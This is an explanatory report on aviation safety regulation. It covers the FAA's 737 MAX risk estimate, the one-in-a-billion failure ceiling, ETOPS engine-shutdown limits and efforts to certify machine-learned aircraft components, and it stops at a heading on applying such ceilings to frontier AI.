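After a Lion Air 737 Max crashed in October 2018, the FAA issued a directive to pilots on 7 November and completed a TARAM risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The agency estimated that the Max fleet would have 15.4 more fatal accidents without a fix. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that this estimate assumed 4,800 aircraft and a fleet life of about 45 years. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives a fleet life of 30 to 40 years and puts the predicted deaths at 2,921.

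The accident rate behind the estimate can be worked out roughly by assuming that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 45 years:

- Fleet hours: 4,800 × 3,000 × 45 = 6.5 × 10⁸
- Accident rate: 15.4 / (6.5 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour
- Deaths per accident: 2,921 / 15.4 = 190

That rate is 24 times the certification limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and the expected number of deaths is almost a thousand times the fleet guideline of three. But the risk to one passenger on one flight is about a quarter of the individual guideline, and far below the level at which the draft handbook would restrict flights.

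The forecast was less urgent than it sounds because most of the 15 accidents lay decades ahead, when the fleet would be much larger. About 400 aircraft were in service in early 2019. At the estimated rate, they would reach one expected death in about 67 days and three in about 200, which could seem to leave months for a repair.

The second crash came 97 days after the FAA finished the analysis. The expected number of accidents in that time was 0.008, so either the FAA was very unlucky or its estimate was far too low. The most likely error is in the assumption about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. If that assumption went into the estimate, changing the failure rate from one crew in 100 to one in two would make the accident rate 50 times as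 high, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is above the level at which the draft handbook calls for urgent action and as few passenger flights as practical.

### What the FAA did with the estimate

The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the accidents, told Congress in December 2019 that the analysis showed an "unacceptable level of risk". But Aerospace America reports that he defended the decision not to ground the fleet at once, on the grounds that the agency had believed the emergency directive, which did not mention MCAS, was enough.

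After the second crash, some FAA engineers recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked similar, but senior officials waited until 13 March 2019, according to Shepardson's Reuters report on a later inquiry by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Airliner Watch (2023), quoting the same inquiry, reports that one engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the FAA's standard. The engineer never finished it because detailed flight data were lacking.

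The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet and revise the TARAM handbook to use current safety data, and the agency agreed, according to HSToday. Congress also ordered a review of the method by the National Academies, which recommended that the FAA compare the whole range of uncertainty with its guidelines instead of a single best estimate. For the MAX, any plausible assumption about pilots would have put the fleet risk far over the guideline, so a fix was clearly needed. The uncertainty mattered for the more urgent question of whether the aircraft should carry passengers until it was fixed.

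## Can a numeric ceiling be enforced without prescribed methods?

A regulator can enforce a limit of one in a billion flight hours without writing methods of analysis into law. But it needs some agreement with applicants on how to calculate the failure rate, as well as requirements besides the limit, and aviation has both.

### The argument for prescribing methods

The argument has four steps:

1. Breaches of a very low ceiling are too rare for anyone to count them in time to act.
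2. The regulator therefore has to judge a prediction instead of a record.
3. Nobody can compare a prediction with the ceiling, or with another applicant's prediction, unless the analysts used the same methods and data conventions.
4. The regulator therefore has to prescribe those methods and conventions.

The first step is right about small and moderate breaches. A failure condition at ten times the limit would produce 0.6 expected occurrences in the hypothetical fleet's 60 million hours, so there is a 55 percent chance that the fleet would retire without the failure ever occurring. Very large breaches show up sooner. The 787 batteries failed twice in 52,000 hours, which made it clear without statistical analysis that the prediction was wrong. But the evidence in such cases is the failure itself, and the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

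The second step leaves out the option of judging the design. A regulator can reject a design in which two channels share a power supply without deciding whether any failure rate is accurate.

The third step is the most solid. Take a system that matters only when the aircraft lands in a crosswind above 20 knots, and suppose that two independent failures disable it on one landing in a million. The FAA lists two accepted figures for how often an aircraft meets such a wind during take-off or landing: one flight in 100, from older guidance, and three in 1,000, from Dutch research. The analyst also has to convert the result to an hourly rate. On a five-hour flight, the same system can produce any of these answers:

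| Analyst's choices | Probability per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wind on 1 flight in 100, divided by one hour | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Ten times the limit |
| Wind on 3 flights in 1,000, divided by one hour | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | Just inside the FAA's factor of three |
| Wind on 3 flights in 1,000, divided by five hours | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes easily |

The FAA's conventions rule out the last row because they require applicants to divide the risk of a brief phase of flight by one hour. This reduces the spread from a factor of 17 to about three, which is still large enough to determine whether the design passes.

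Other conventions prevent applicants from benefiting when data is missing. For conditions the aircraft is designed to fly in, such as cloud that forces the pilots to rely on instruments, the analyst should normally use a probability of 1. For some conditions, such as air colder than −70°C, the FAA has no accepted figure, and the applicant has to justify any value below 1.

The fourth step goes too far, because applicants and regulators can agree on methods without making them compulsory. American practice since 2024 is an example.

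### What the FAA took out of the rule in 2024

Before the 2024 revision, paragraph (d) of section 25.1309 required applicants to show compliance by analysis, with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary. It listed what the analysis had to consider, such as the ways a system could fail and the warnings the crew would receive. In its 2022 proposal, the FAA called this "a particular, yet incomplete, process" and moved it to the advisory circular, as an industry working group had recommended. The list left out the complexity of the design, common causes of several failures, and the crew's workload, among other things.

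Methods written into a regulation also go out of date. For more than a decade before the change, the FAA issued findings of equivalent safety that let applicants use the working group's newer criteria and draft guidance instead of the existing rule.

The FAA describes section 25.1309 as a performance-based rule, meaning that it sets a result and lets the applicant choose how to achieve it. This affected the wording for catastrophic failure conditions that need only two failures. The European rule's test is whether more "redundancy" is practical. Garmin and two industry associations wanted the same word in the American rule, but the FAA kept "fault tolerance" because "redundancy" might seem to require a particular feature. An applicant can provide fault tolerance with a monitor that reveals a hidden failure, without adding another channel.

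Some parts of the rule are still fixed. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the failure is calculated to be, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 on latent failures is worded more strictly than the 10⁻⁹ limit. A working group had proposed a latent-failure limit "on the order of" 1 in 1,000, but the FAA says that it and the Canadian regulator dissented because the phrase would defeat the purpose of a clear criterion. The final rule omits the phrase, but the FAA's guidance still uses it for the 10⁻⁹ limit.

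The FAA also lets engineering judgment overrule the 10⁻⁹ figure and, for simple, conventional systems, replace it, so meeting the figure is neither sufficient nor always necessary.

An applicant is legally free to choose its method, but the choice is narrower in practice. The FAA recommends early agreement on any means of compliance, and it can ask for more evidence even from an applicant that followed the circular. A company with an unfamiliar method cannot be confident that years of analysis will be accepted until it has persuaded the agency that the method works. Most companies therefore have good reason to use the standard method.

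Congress added some procedure in the 2020 certification act, which requires a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an existing large aircraft to carry out a system safety assessment, give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it, and keep the documents traceable. It seems sensible for the law to fix what the applicant must disclose and let the method of calculation change as engineers learn more. Disclosure matters more than the method, since the FAA's engineers had reviewed MCAS without seeing Boeing's main assumptions.

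It is too early to tell whether moving the methods into guidance has affected safety. The FAA did not intend the move to change the evaluations that applicants perform, and aircraft designed under the new text have barely begun to appear.

### Where aviation gives up the number

The FAA does not apply the billion-hour limit to every failure. Four kinds are wholly or partly exempt from paragraph (b), and the calculations exclude crew error.

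| Subject | Why the limit does not apply | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Escape slides and emergency lighting | Evacuations vary too much for anyone to assign them a probability | Required design features or specific reliability demonstrations |
| Single failures in the brakes | The outcome depends on the circumstances of each landing | The failure may at most double the braking distance |
| Burst engine rotors | Other rules already cover them | Applicants must make bursts rare and limit the damage they cause |
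| Jammed flight controls | Probabilities are impractical to calculate | Applicants must assume the jam and show that the aircraft can still land |
| Mistakes by the crew | The FAA does not consider a numerical assessment feasible | Clear warnings, reasonable workload, and checks by specialists or in simulators |

These exceptions support the third step of the argument. Where the FAA and the industry have no workable way to calculate a probability, the FAA asks for something an inspector can check, such as a braking distance, instead of keeping the ceiling and accepting whatever figure an applicant produces.

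The exemptions are narrow. For example, if a burst brake line also stopped the spoilers from deploying on the ground, the FAA would apply the ordinary limits to that failure.

The FAA abandoned a numeric limit for jammed controls. The earlier rule let applicants disregard a jam if they could show it was extremely improbable. According to the FAA, applicants generally couldn't show this except for the last moments before landing, when the exposure is very short. The agency therefore decided that applicants should assume the jam occurs, regardless of its probability.

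Replacing a probability with a fixed requirement did not end the arguments, because people still had to agree on a convention for applying it. The applicant has to consider a control jam at any "normally encountered" position. After two Boeing 737 accidents, people disagreed over whether that meant the small movements of routine flight or a control surface at full deflection. The NTSB wanted full deflection, which is much harder to design for. The FAA proposed a statistical limit, the largest deflection expected in 1,000 random flights.

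The replacement is weaker for crew error. The FAA lets the analyst assume a correct response or, if specialists find that unreasonable, change the task or the system. The analysis therefore relies on the crew completely or not at all, and Boeing assumed that 737 MAX crews would always counter MCAS. With a numerical estimate, however uncertain, someone would have had to state how many crews in a hundred might fail.

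### A failure rate that regulators can count

Engine shutdowns happen often enough to count, and American regulators use them to decide how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. The basic limit is 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. Airlines need special approval to go further, under a system called ETOPS (extended operations). The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned this system from guidance into regulation and describes how it developed.

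Approval depends on the in-flight shutdown rate for a particular combination of aircraft and engine, averaged over the past 12 months. The world fleet and each airline have separate limits. ARSA (2024), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, quotes the first two world-fleet limits in its training material. The airline limits come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* (2008) and were still in the Code in February 2026. The current Code also has a stricter world-fleet limit for the longest routes.

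| Maximum diversion time | World-fleet limit, shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Airline rate that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once all the airlines have made the required corrections | Above 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes, or 207 in the North Pacific | 0.02 | Above 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.01 | Above 0.02 |

A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours is one shutdown in 50,000 engine hours. Suppose 500 twin-engine aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. Their engines run for a total of three million hours, so a fleet exactly at the limit would have about 60 shutdowns a year. If the true rate doubled, there would be about 120, far too many to attribute to chance. A catastrophic failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.0015 times in the same year's 1.5 million flight hours.

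Regulators can therefore respond to the count itself. If the world fleet exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the aircraft and engine manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can then order corrections or withdraw the approval for long routes. An airline that exceeds its own limit must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors and report within 30 days.

The milder response to an airline makes sense statistically, because automatic grounding would sometimes punish an airline for bad luck. An airline with 20 of these aircraft runs its engines for 120,000 hours a year, so four shutdowns in a year would put it over the limit of 0.03 per 1,000 engine hours. An airline whose true rate was only 0.02 would have four or more in about 22 percent of years.

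Even here, regulators sometimes approve an aircraft before its engine shutdowns can be counted. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, the usual route to approval requires at least 250,000 engine hours in service, which would include about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. But with the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve a new aircraft for these flights without that service record. Approval then rests at first on a prediction, which airline service soon begins to test.

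### Better engines and longer routes

Airlines used more reliable engines to fly farther from land. The FAA reports that as reliability grew, the industry pressed harder for it to relax the 60-minute limit. The agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it added 207 minutes for some North Pacific flights, and the 2007 rule made longer diversions possible. Twin-engine flights under the system rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

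A rough calculation shows how much of the benefit went into distance. Suppose each engine fails at a rate of λ per hour and the aircraft is D hours from an airport. If failures are independent, the rate at which one engine fails and the other then fails during the diversion is about:

2λ × λD = 2λ²D

| Shutdown rate per 1,000 hours | Diversion time | Loss of both engines, per hour flown at that distance |
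|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The diversion in the second row is 50 percent longer than in the first, but the risk is about three quarters lower. With a shutdown rate of 0.02, the risk on a two-hour diversion would have been 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the longer routes offset part of the reduction in risk, but far from all of it.

The result depends on the engines failing independently, which regulators can't confirm by counting single shutdowns. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore also bars an airline from working on the same critical system on both engines during one visit if a mistake could make that system fail. If the work is unavoidable, a different technician must work on the second engine or a second qualified person must supervise, and someone must verify the result. The aircraft must also have at least three independent electrical generators,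 and its cargo fire suppression must last 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion. Regulators don't accept a low shutdown count in place of these protections.

### Trading one safeguard for another

If the ceiling were the only rule, a manufacturer could omit redundancy by claiming high reliability. On one-hour flights, two independent channels that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour will both fail at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A single channel with a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹ would also meet the limit and would save weight and money, so only the ban on catastrophic single failures prevents a manufacturer from using it.

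The case for the ban is easier to see if both manufacturers underestimate each channel's failure rate by a factor of ten. The two channels then fail at 10⁻⁴ each, and the rate for losing both rises a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁸. The single channel also fails at 10⁻⁸, so the two designs are equally dangerous. Redundancy therefore does not in itself protect against a wrong estimate.

The two designs differ in how soon operators would discover a problem. In a fleet that flies 300,000 hours a year, operators of the two-channel aircraft would expect about six single-channel failures a year but see about 60. They would know within months that something was wrong, almost certainly before an aircraft lost both channels. Operators of the single-channel fleet would expect 0.003 failures a year and would learn of the problem only from the first failure, which would cause an accident.

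The same reasoning applies to systems that protect against a rare event. The FAA accepts a figure of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in the cargo compartment. If an uncontrolled fire is catastrophic, the fire protection system could be out of action on one flight in 35 and still meet the ceiling. Under FAA guidance, however, any single failure that disables such a system should meet the standard for a major failure condition, about 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the applicant can't use the rarity of fires to justify poor protection.

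Fixed requirements make designs less flexible. A manufacturer gets no credit for a single part, however reliable it is. A second channel adds weight and has its own breakdowns, which delay flights and create work for mechanics. Features can also stay compulsory after better designs have made them unnecessary.

The FAA's 2024 revision removed two requirements of this last kind for thrust reversers. The old rules required that the crew be able to return a reverser to forward thrust, and that the engine produce no more than idle thrust if the reverser deployed in flight. The FAA concluded that a design doesn't need these features if it meets the general systems rule without them. Applicants can now either show that the aircraft can be flown safely with a reverser deployed, or treat deployment as catastrophic and meet the full set of limits. The agency had already let applicants combine the two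 approaches, using controllability in some parts of flight and reliability in others, which allowed more freedom in design and inspection intervals.

This kind of trade is safer than one under a numeric ceiling alone because the ban on single failures still applies when the applicant relies on reliability. The latent-failure limits similarly let a rarer active failure compensate for a longer-hidden one, but only until the probability of the hidden failure reaches 1 in 1,000. For catastrophic failures, the loss of flexibility seems worth accepting because nobody can verify that a single part is reliable enough to meet the ceiling by itself. The argument would be weaker for major failures, which the ban does not cover, because testing and service records can support their claimed rates.

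### What research on regulation suggests

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) proposed a way to choose between kinds of rule. If a regulator can measure the outcome, it can set a performance standard. If firms are similar enough that one solution suits them all, it can prescribe the technology. If neither is true, it can require firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them.

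Aircraft systems fit the last case best. Regulators can't measure a rate of 10⁻⁹, and a design rule that suits one flight-control system may not suit another. Section 25.1309 contains a limit, as a performance standard does, but much of what an applicant does to comply is risk analysis and planning. For engine shutdowns, which can be measured, the regulator does use a performance standard.

Flexible rules also need someone competent to check the results. New Zealand replaced detailed building requirements with performance goals in the early 1990s, and many houses built afterwards leaked and rotted. May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, traced the failure partly to weak accountability. The comparison with aviation is loose, since leaks are easy to recognise once they happen, but weak checking is more dangerous when defects are harder to see.

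### Safety cases, monitoring and liability

One alternative is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended it in place of detailed rules. The operator identifies the hazards, chooses its methods and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It cannot operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case.

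A safety case suits unusual designs and makes the applicant state its reasoning. But it also makes approvals harder to compare, and the people writing it have an interest in its conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to address the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was already safe. Having to make a full argument for safety did not make them question that assumption. Aircraft certification already resembles a safety case in some ways, but an applicant can't use an argument to exempt a design from the single-failure ban.

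A second alternative is to monitor outcomes and act on bad results. This can prevent catastrophes only if less serious events give warning, as single engine shutdowns do for the loss of both engines. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew recovered from faulty MCAS activations, but this warning did not stop the next flight. Airlines must report an engine shutdown under the long-range programme within 96 hours, which is soon enough to detect a trend but would have been too late to prevent the Lion Air crash.

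The third option is to make manufacturers pay for the harm they cause and leave the methods to them. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that liability works best when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, and badly when firms could not pay for the damage or might escape a lawsuit. Large aircraft manufacturers do know more than regulators, and investigators usually find out why an aircraft crashed.

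Suppose a crash costs the manufacturer $1 billion. Over the 60 million hours of the hypothetical fleet, the expected cost of a failure condition is $60 million at 10⁻⁹ per hour and $600 million at 10⁻⁸. A company that knew it had the worse design would have a strong reason to fix it, but neither the company nor the FAA can measure the rate before the aircraft enters service. Under liability alone, the manufacturer and its insurers would predict the rate themselves, and nobody outside would have to agree with their prediction before passengers board.

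## Can machine-learned components in aircraft be approved under the same rule?

The probability limits are the same for learned components, but regulators are not yet ready to accept them where a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the examples closely enough.

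### What learning from data breaks

Approval of conventional software depends on tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. Durand, Dubois and Moss explain why this fails for a neural network in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). No engineer chose the network's parameters to meet specific requirements, and there are millions of parameters, so nobody can trace how any one affects the output. An inspector can still ask which data the network was trained on. Much of the tracing therefore has to move from the code to the training data.

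Coverage tests also lose most of their value for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. The spoiler decision in the earlier example needed four tests at level A, but a network making the same decision could pass the coverage check with one, and its behaviour on other inputs would still be unknown.

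*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from French industry and research groups, separates three sources of error. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the task well, the training data may be a poor sample of the real world, and training may not find the best parameters. Poor sampling is the hardest to notice. If all the images of runways come from dry summer days, a network can score well on test images from the same days and still fail in snow. Developers therefore have to list the conditions in which the component will operate, estimate how often each will occur, and show that the data match.

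After training, a network's mistakes are design errors that every copy shares, as in conventional software. But developers expect a network to make some mistakes, and they have to say how many are acceptable. According to Durand and colleagues, EASA therefore considers an estimate of a learned component's failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

### A runway detector with a target of 1 in 10,000

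Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their example is a system that uses a camera to help an aircraft land. A network finds the corners of the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The table shows part of their hazard assessment, which they describe as notional.

| Function | Failure | Severity class | Allowed probability per approach |
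|---|---|---|---|
| Provide attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide heading | Heading lost | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Determine height above ground | Estimate lost | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detect the runway (learned) | Runway not detected | Major | 10⁻⁴ |

The learned detector has by far the easiest target, 10⁻⁴ failures per approach, and its assurance level is C. That target would still be too high for a large passenger aircraft. The FAA's convention for brief phases of flight counts one approach as one hour, so the detector's failure rate would be ten times the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition.

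A target of 10⁻⁴ has the advantage of being testable. Showing it with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's airline flew more than 400 flights a week, so if every aircraft had carried the camera, the test would have taken about 75 weeks. At the same pace, demonstrating a target of 10⁻⁹ would take more than 140,000 years.

The test data in the example fall far short of 30,000 approaches. The developers held back 3,488 images from nine flights for the final test, and no landing contributed images to both training and testing. If the network had made no mistakes on these images, and each image counted as an independent trial, the upper bound on its error rate would be 9 × 10⁻⁴ per image. But images from the same landing resemble each other, so they are not independent. If each flight counted as one trial instead, nine successes would give an upper bound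 of about 28 percent on the failure rate.

Durand and colleagues therefore turned to simulation. Their algorithm picks a combination of conditions, runs the detector on a simulated image, and uses the result to choose the next combination, concentrating on the boundary between success and failure. It then fits a simple model of where the detector fails and weights each region by how often an aircraft would be there. The demonstration varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. They stopped after 33 rounds and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target.

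They deliberately stopped early to show what an applicant could do next. One option is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. Another is to tell the developers what kinds of conditions cause failures but withhold the test images, so that they can improve the network without training it on those images.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate the simulator and the assumed mix of conditions are. The estimate also measures the chance of failure at a randomly chosen point on an approach, which differs from the chance that an approach contains a failure, because each aircraft passes through many such points.

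### Why the monitor has to fail independently

The system applies conventional checks to the detector's output. It discards any result with a network confidence score below 0.7. A health monitor checks whether the runway is the expected one, whether the corners form a plausible shape and whether the calculated position has suddenly jumped. Other software compares the position with radio landing guidance, satellite navigation and inertial navigation. Durand and colleagues do not give a failure probability for any of these checks, although their argument depends on them.

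Suppose that an undetected wrong position would be catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach, and that the detector produces a wrong position on one approach in 10,000. The probability that the error gets through is:

P(error gets through) = P(detector wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the detector is wrong)

The second factor must therefore be no more than 10⁻⁵. If the two fail independently, a monitor that fails on one approach in 100,000 is good enough. But a low sun or fog could defeat both. In this invented case, one approach in 1,000 has severe glare:

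| Approaches | Share | Detector wrong | Monitor fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With glare | 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Without glare | 99.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| All | 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column gives each group's contribution to the total. The detector and the monitor each still meet their own targets on average, so testing them separately would not reveal that errors get through about 800 times as often as the limit allows.

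Measuring the second factor directly would again take an impractical amount of testing. To show that the monitor misses at most one error in 100,000, testers would need to see it catch about 300,000 real detector errors without a miss. If the detector makes one error per 10,000 approaches, that would take about three billion approaches. It would be practical to feed the monitor 300,000 artificial errors instead, but the result would hold only if those errors resembled the ones the network really makes.

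Some checks in the Xwing example are much more independent than others. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, it may do so with high confidence and place the corners in a neat shape, so the mistake could pass both the confidence check and the shape check. Satellite navigation does not use the camera, so comparing the two would probably expose the mistake. However, a camera system is most useful when satellite signals are missing, and this best check is unavailable then.

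### Single channel, monitor and backup

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of building a learned component into an aircraft system. The table gives the assurance levels that existing practice might allow for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

| Design | Possible assurance levels | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel: the learned component works alone | Learned component A | Its failure rate is unknown |
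| Monitored channel: a monitor blocks or flags bad outputs | Monitor A, learned component C | Blocking an output leaves the aircraft without the function |
| Simpler backup: a conventional system takes over | Backup A, learned component C | The learned component has to recognise its own failure |
| Monitor and backup: the monitor switches to the backup | Monitor and backup A, learned component C | The monitor has to catch every dangerous error in time |

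Fenn and colleagues think a single channel may be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal, but probably not for anything more demanding. They know of no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate. EASA and the company Daedalean claimed in 2020 to have a method, but withheld the explanation from the public version of their report.

A backup alone protects against a component that stops working, which is easy to notice. A learned component is more likely to keep running and give a wrong answer, and there is little evidence that networks for tasks such as vision can detect their own errors. Runtime assurance, which combines a monitor with a backup, handles both kinds of failure. It has a good record in aviation with conventional software. Fenn and colleagues cite, for example, an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground.

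With a learned component, most of the difficulty moves to designing the monitor. If the monitor checks the network's inputs, engineers need to know in advance where the network performs badly. If it checks the outputs, they have to define a safe output without reference to what the camera saw. They can also give the monitor its own sensor, for example to measure visibility and reject results in conditions the network never trained for. Jha, Rushby and Shankar objected to this last option in 2020, arguing that the main system will surely perceive the world better than its monitor.

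Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are also learned, so approving them raises the same problem as approving the component they monitor. For a level A design, the monitor must also detect all of the learned component's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues are unsure that anyone can achieve this. They are more hopeful that engineers can keep a failure of the learned component from disabling the monitor, because engineers already know how to isolate one program from another.

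If a conventional backup can do the whole job at level A, the aircraft may not need the network. A simpler backup, such as one that only breaks off the landing and climbs away, leaves a reason to use the network, but it is acceptable only if the aircraft can safely do without the full function as often as the monitor rejects the network. That seems reasonable for a runway detector, since pilots already abandon landings when they lose sight of the runway. A safe fallback would be much harder to find for a network that moved the elevators.

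### Proof for a collision-avoidance network

When a task has few inputs, mathematical analysis can replace some of this testing. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The original system is a large lookup table, and engineers trained neural networks to reproduce it using much less memory.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of an experimental version with 45 networks. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Six layers of 50 units connect the inputs to the outputs, giving each network about 13,000 parameters.

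Each unit outputs its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once the units that output zero are known, the network reduces to linear equations. The verification program searches a stated range of inputs for one that breaks a property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in that range. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, so the program has to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

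Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing, within the ranges they specified. And they found that one network violated a required property on an input that random testing could easily have missed.

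Fenn and colleagues discuss a later design by Damour and colleagues that keeps a lookup table for the situations in which the networks perform badly. Its developers use formal verification to show that the networks agree with the table elsewhere. This is strong evidence, but it doesn't lower the assurance level required of the networks. The table and the networks each work alone in their own range of situations, so each has to meet the full requirement.

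These proofs do not extend easily to a runway detector. In 2023, Durand and colleagues found that formal tools were too slow for realistic aerospace networks and limited to small, simple ones. Most methods for images cover small changes to individual pixels, but images taken in flight also vary in brightness and scale. A more fundamental obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that contains a runway, whereas engineers can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few numbers. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still listed formal analysis of neural networks among the emerging methods that might become accepted means of compliance.

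### What regulators admit in late 2026

EASA wrote general guidance before approving any products, while the FAA works through individual projects and intends to generalise from them. Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its intended role is like that of DO-178C for conventional software.

| Document | Most severe failure admitted | Learning methods admitted |
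|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Major (no level A or B items at first) | Supervised, completed before use |
| FAA's AI safety assurance roadmap (2024) | No fixed limit, but starts with cases such as level D advice | Initially, models that stop learning before use |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Major (up to level C) | Supervised, completed before use |

In supervised learning, the training examples come with the right answers. The restriction to models that no longer learn is sensible because a component that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the regulator approved.

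EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people, and a second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

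In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and "advanced automation", where the human may be absent during the operation. EASA's guidance is therefore ahead of its rules, and the draft does not approve the use of the techniques it discusses.

The joint standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation on the draft, reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, gives a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

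According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to measure the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the operating conditions. That is reasonable, because even for conventional software the link between a development process and a failure rate is weak.

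In the FAA's first worked case, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Bad advice would have only a minor effect because the pilot chooses the altitude, so the function is level D. Collins described the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA agreed in a formal issue paper on how the company could show compliance. That agreement does not itself approve the finished product.

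No regulator appears to have certified a learned component for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to approve its first learned components of any kind by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that the first uses would likely be runway-overrun warnings, followed by the detection of other traffic.

An applicant might still try to use a level C network in a function whose failure would be catastrophic and rely on a level A monitor to catch the network's errors. EASA does not reduce the assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system, and the FAA gave Collins no such reduction. The joint committee had failed to agree on any initial guidance for levels A and B. The applicant would have to persuade the regulator, case by case, that the monitor catches errors in conditions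 nobody thought to test.

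## What would a one-in-a-billion ceiling for frontier AI lack?

A one-in-a-billion ceiling for frontier AI would lack an agreed unit of exposure, a complete list of failure conditions and reliable failure rates to put into the calculation. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, including agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would be easier to apply to these models than its numerical limit.

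### Proposals that borrow from aviation

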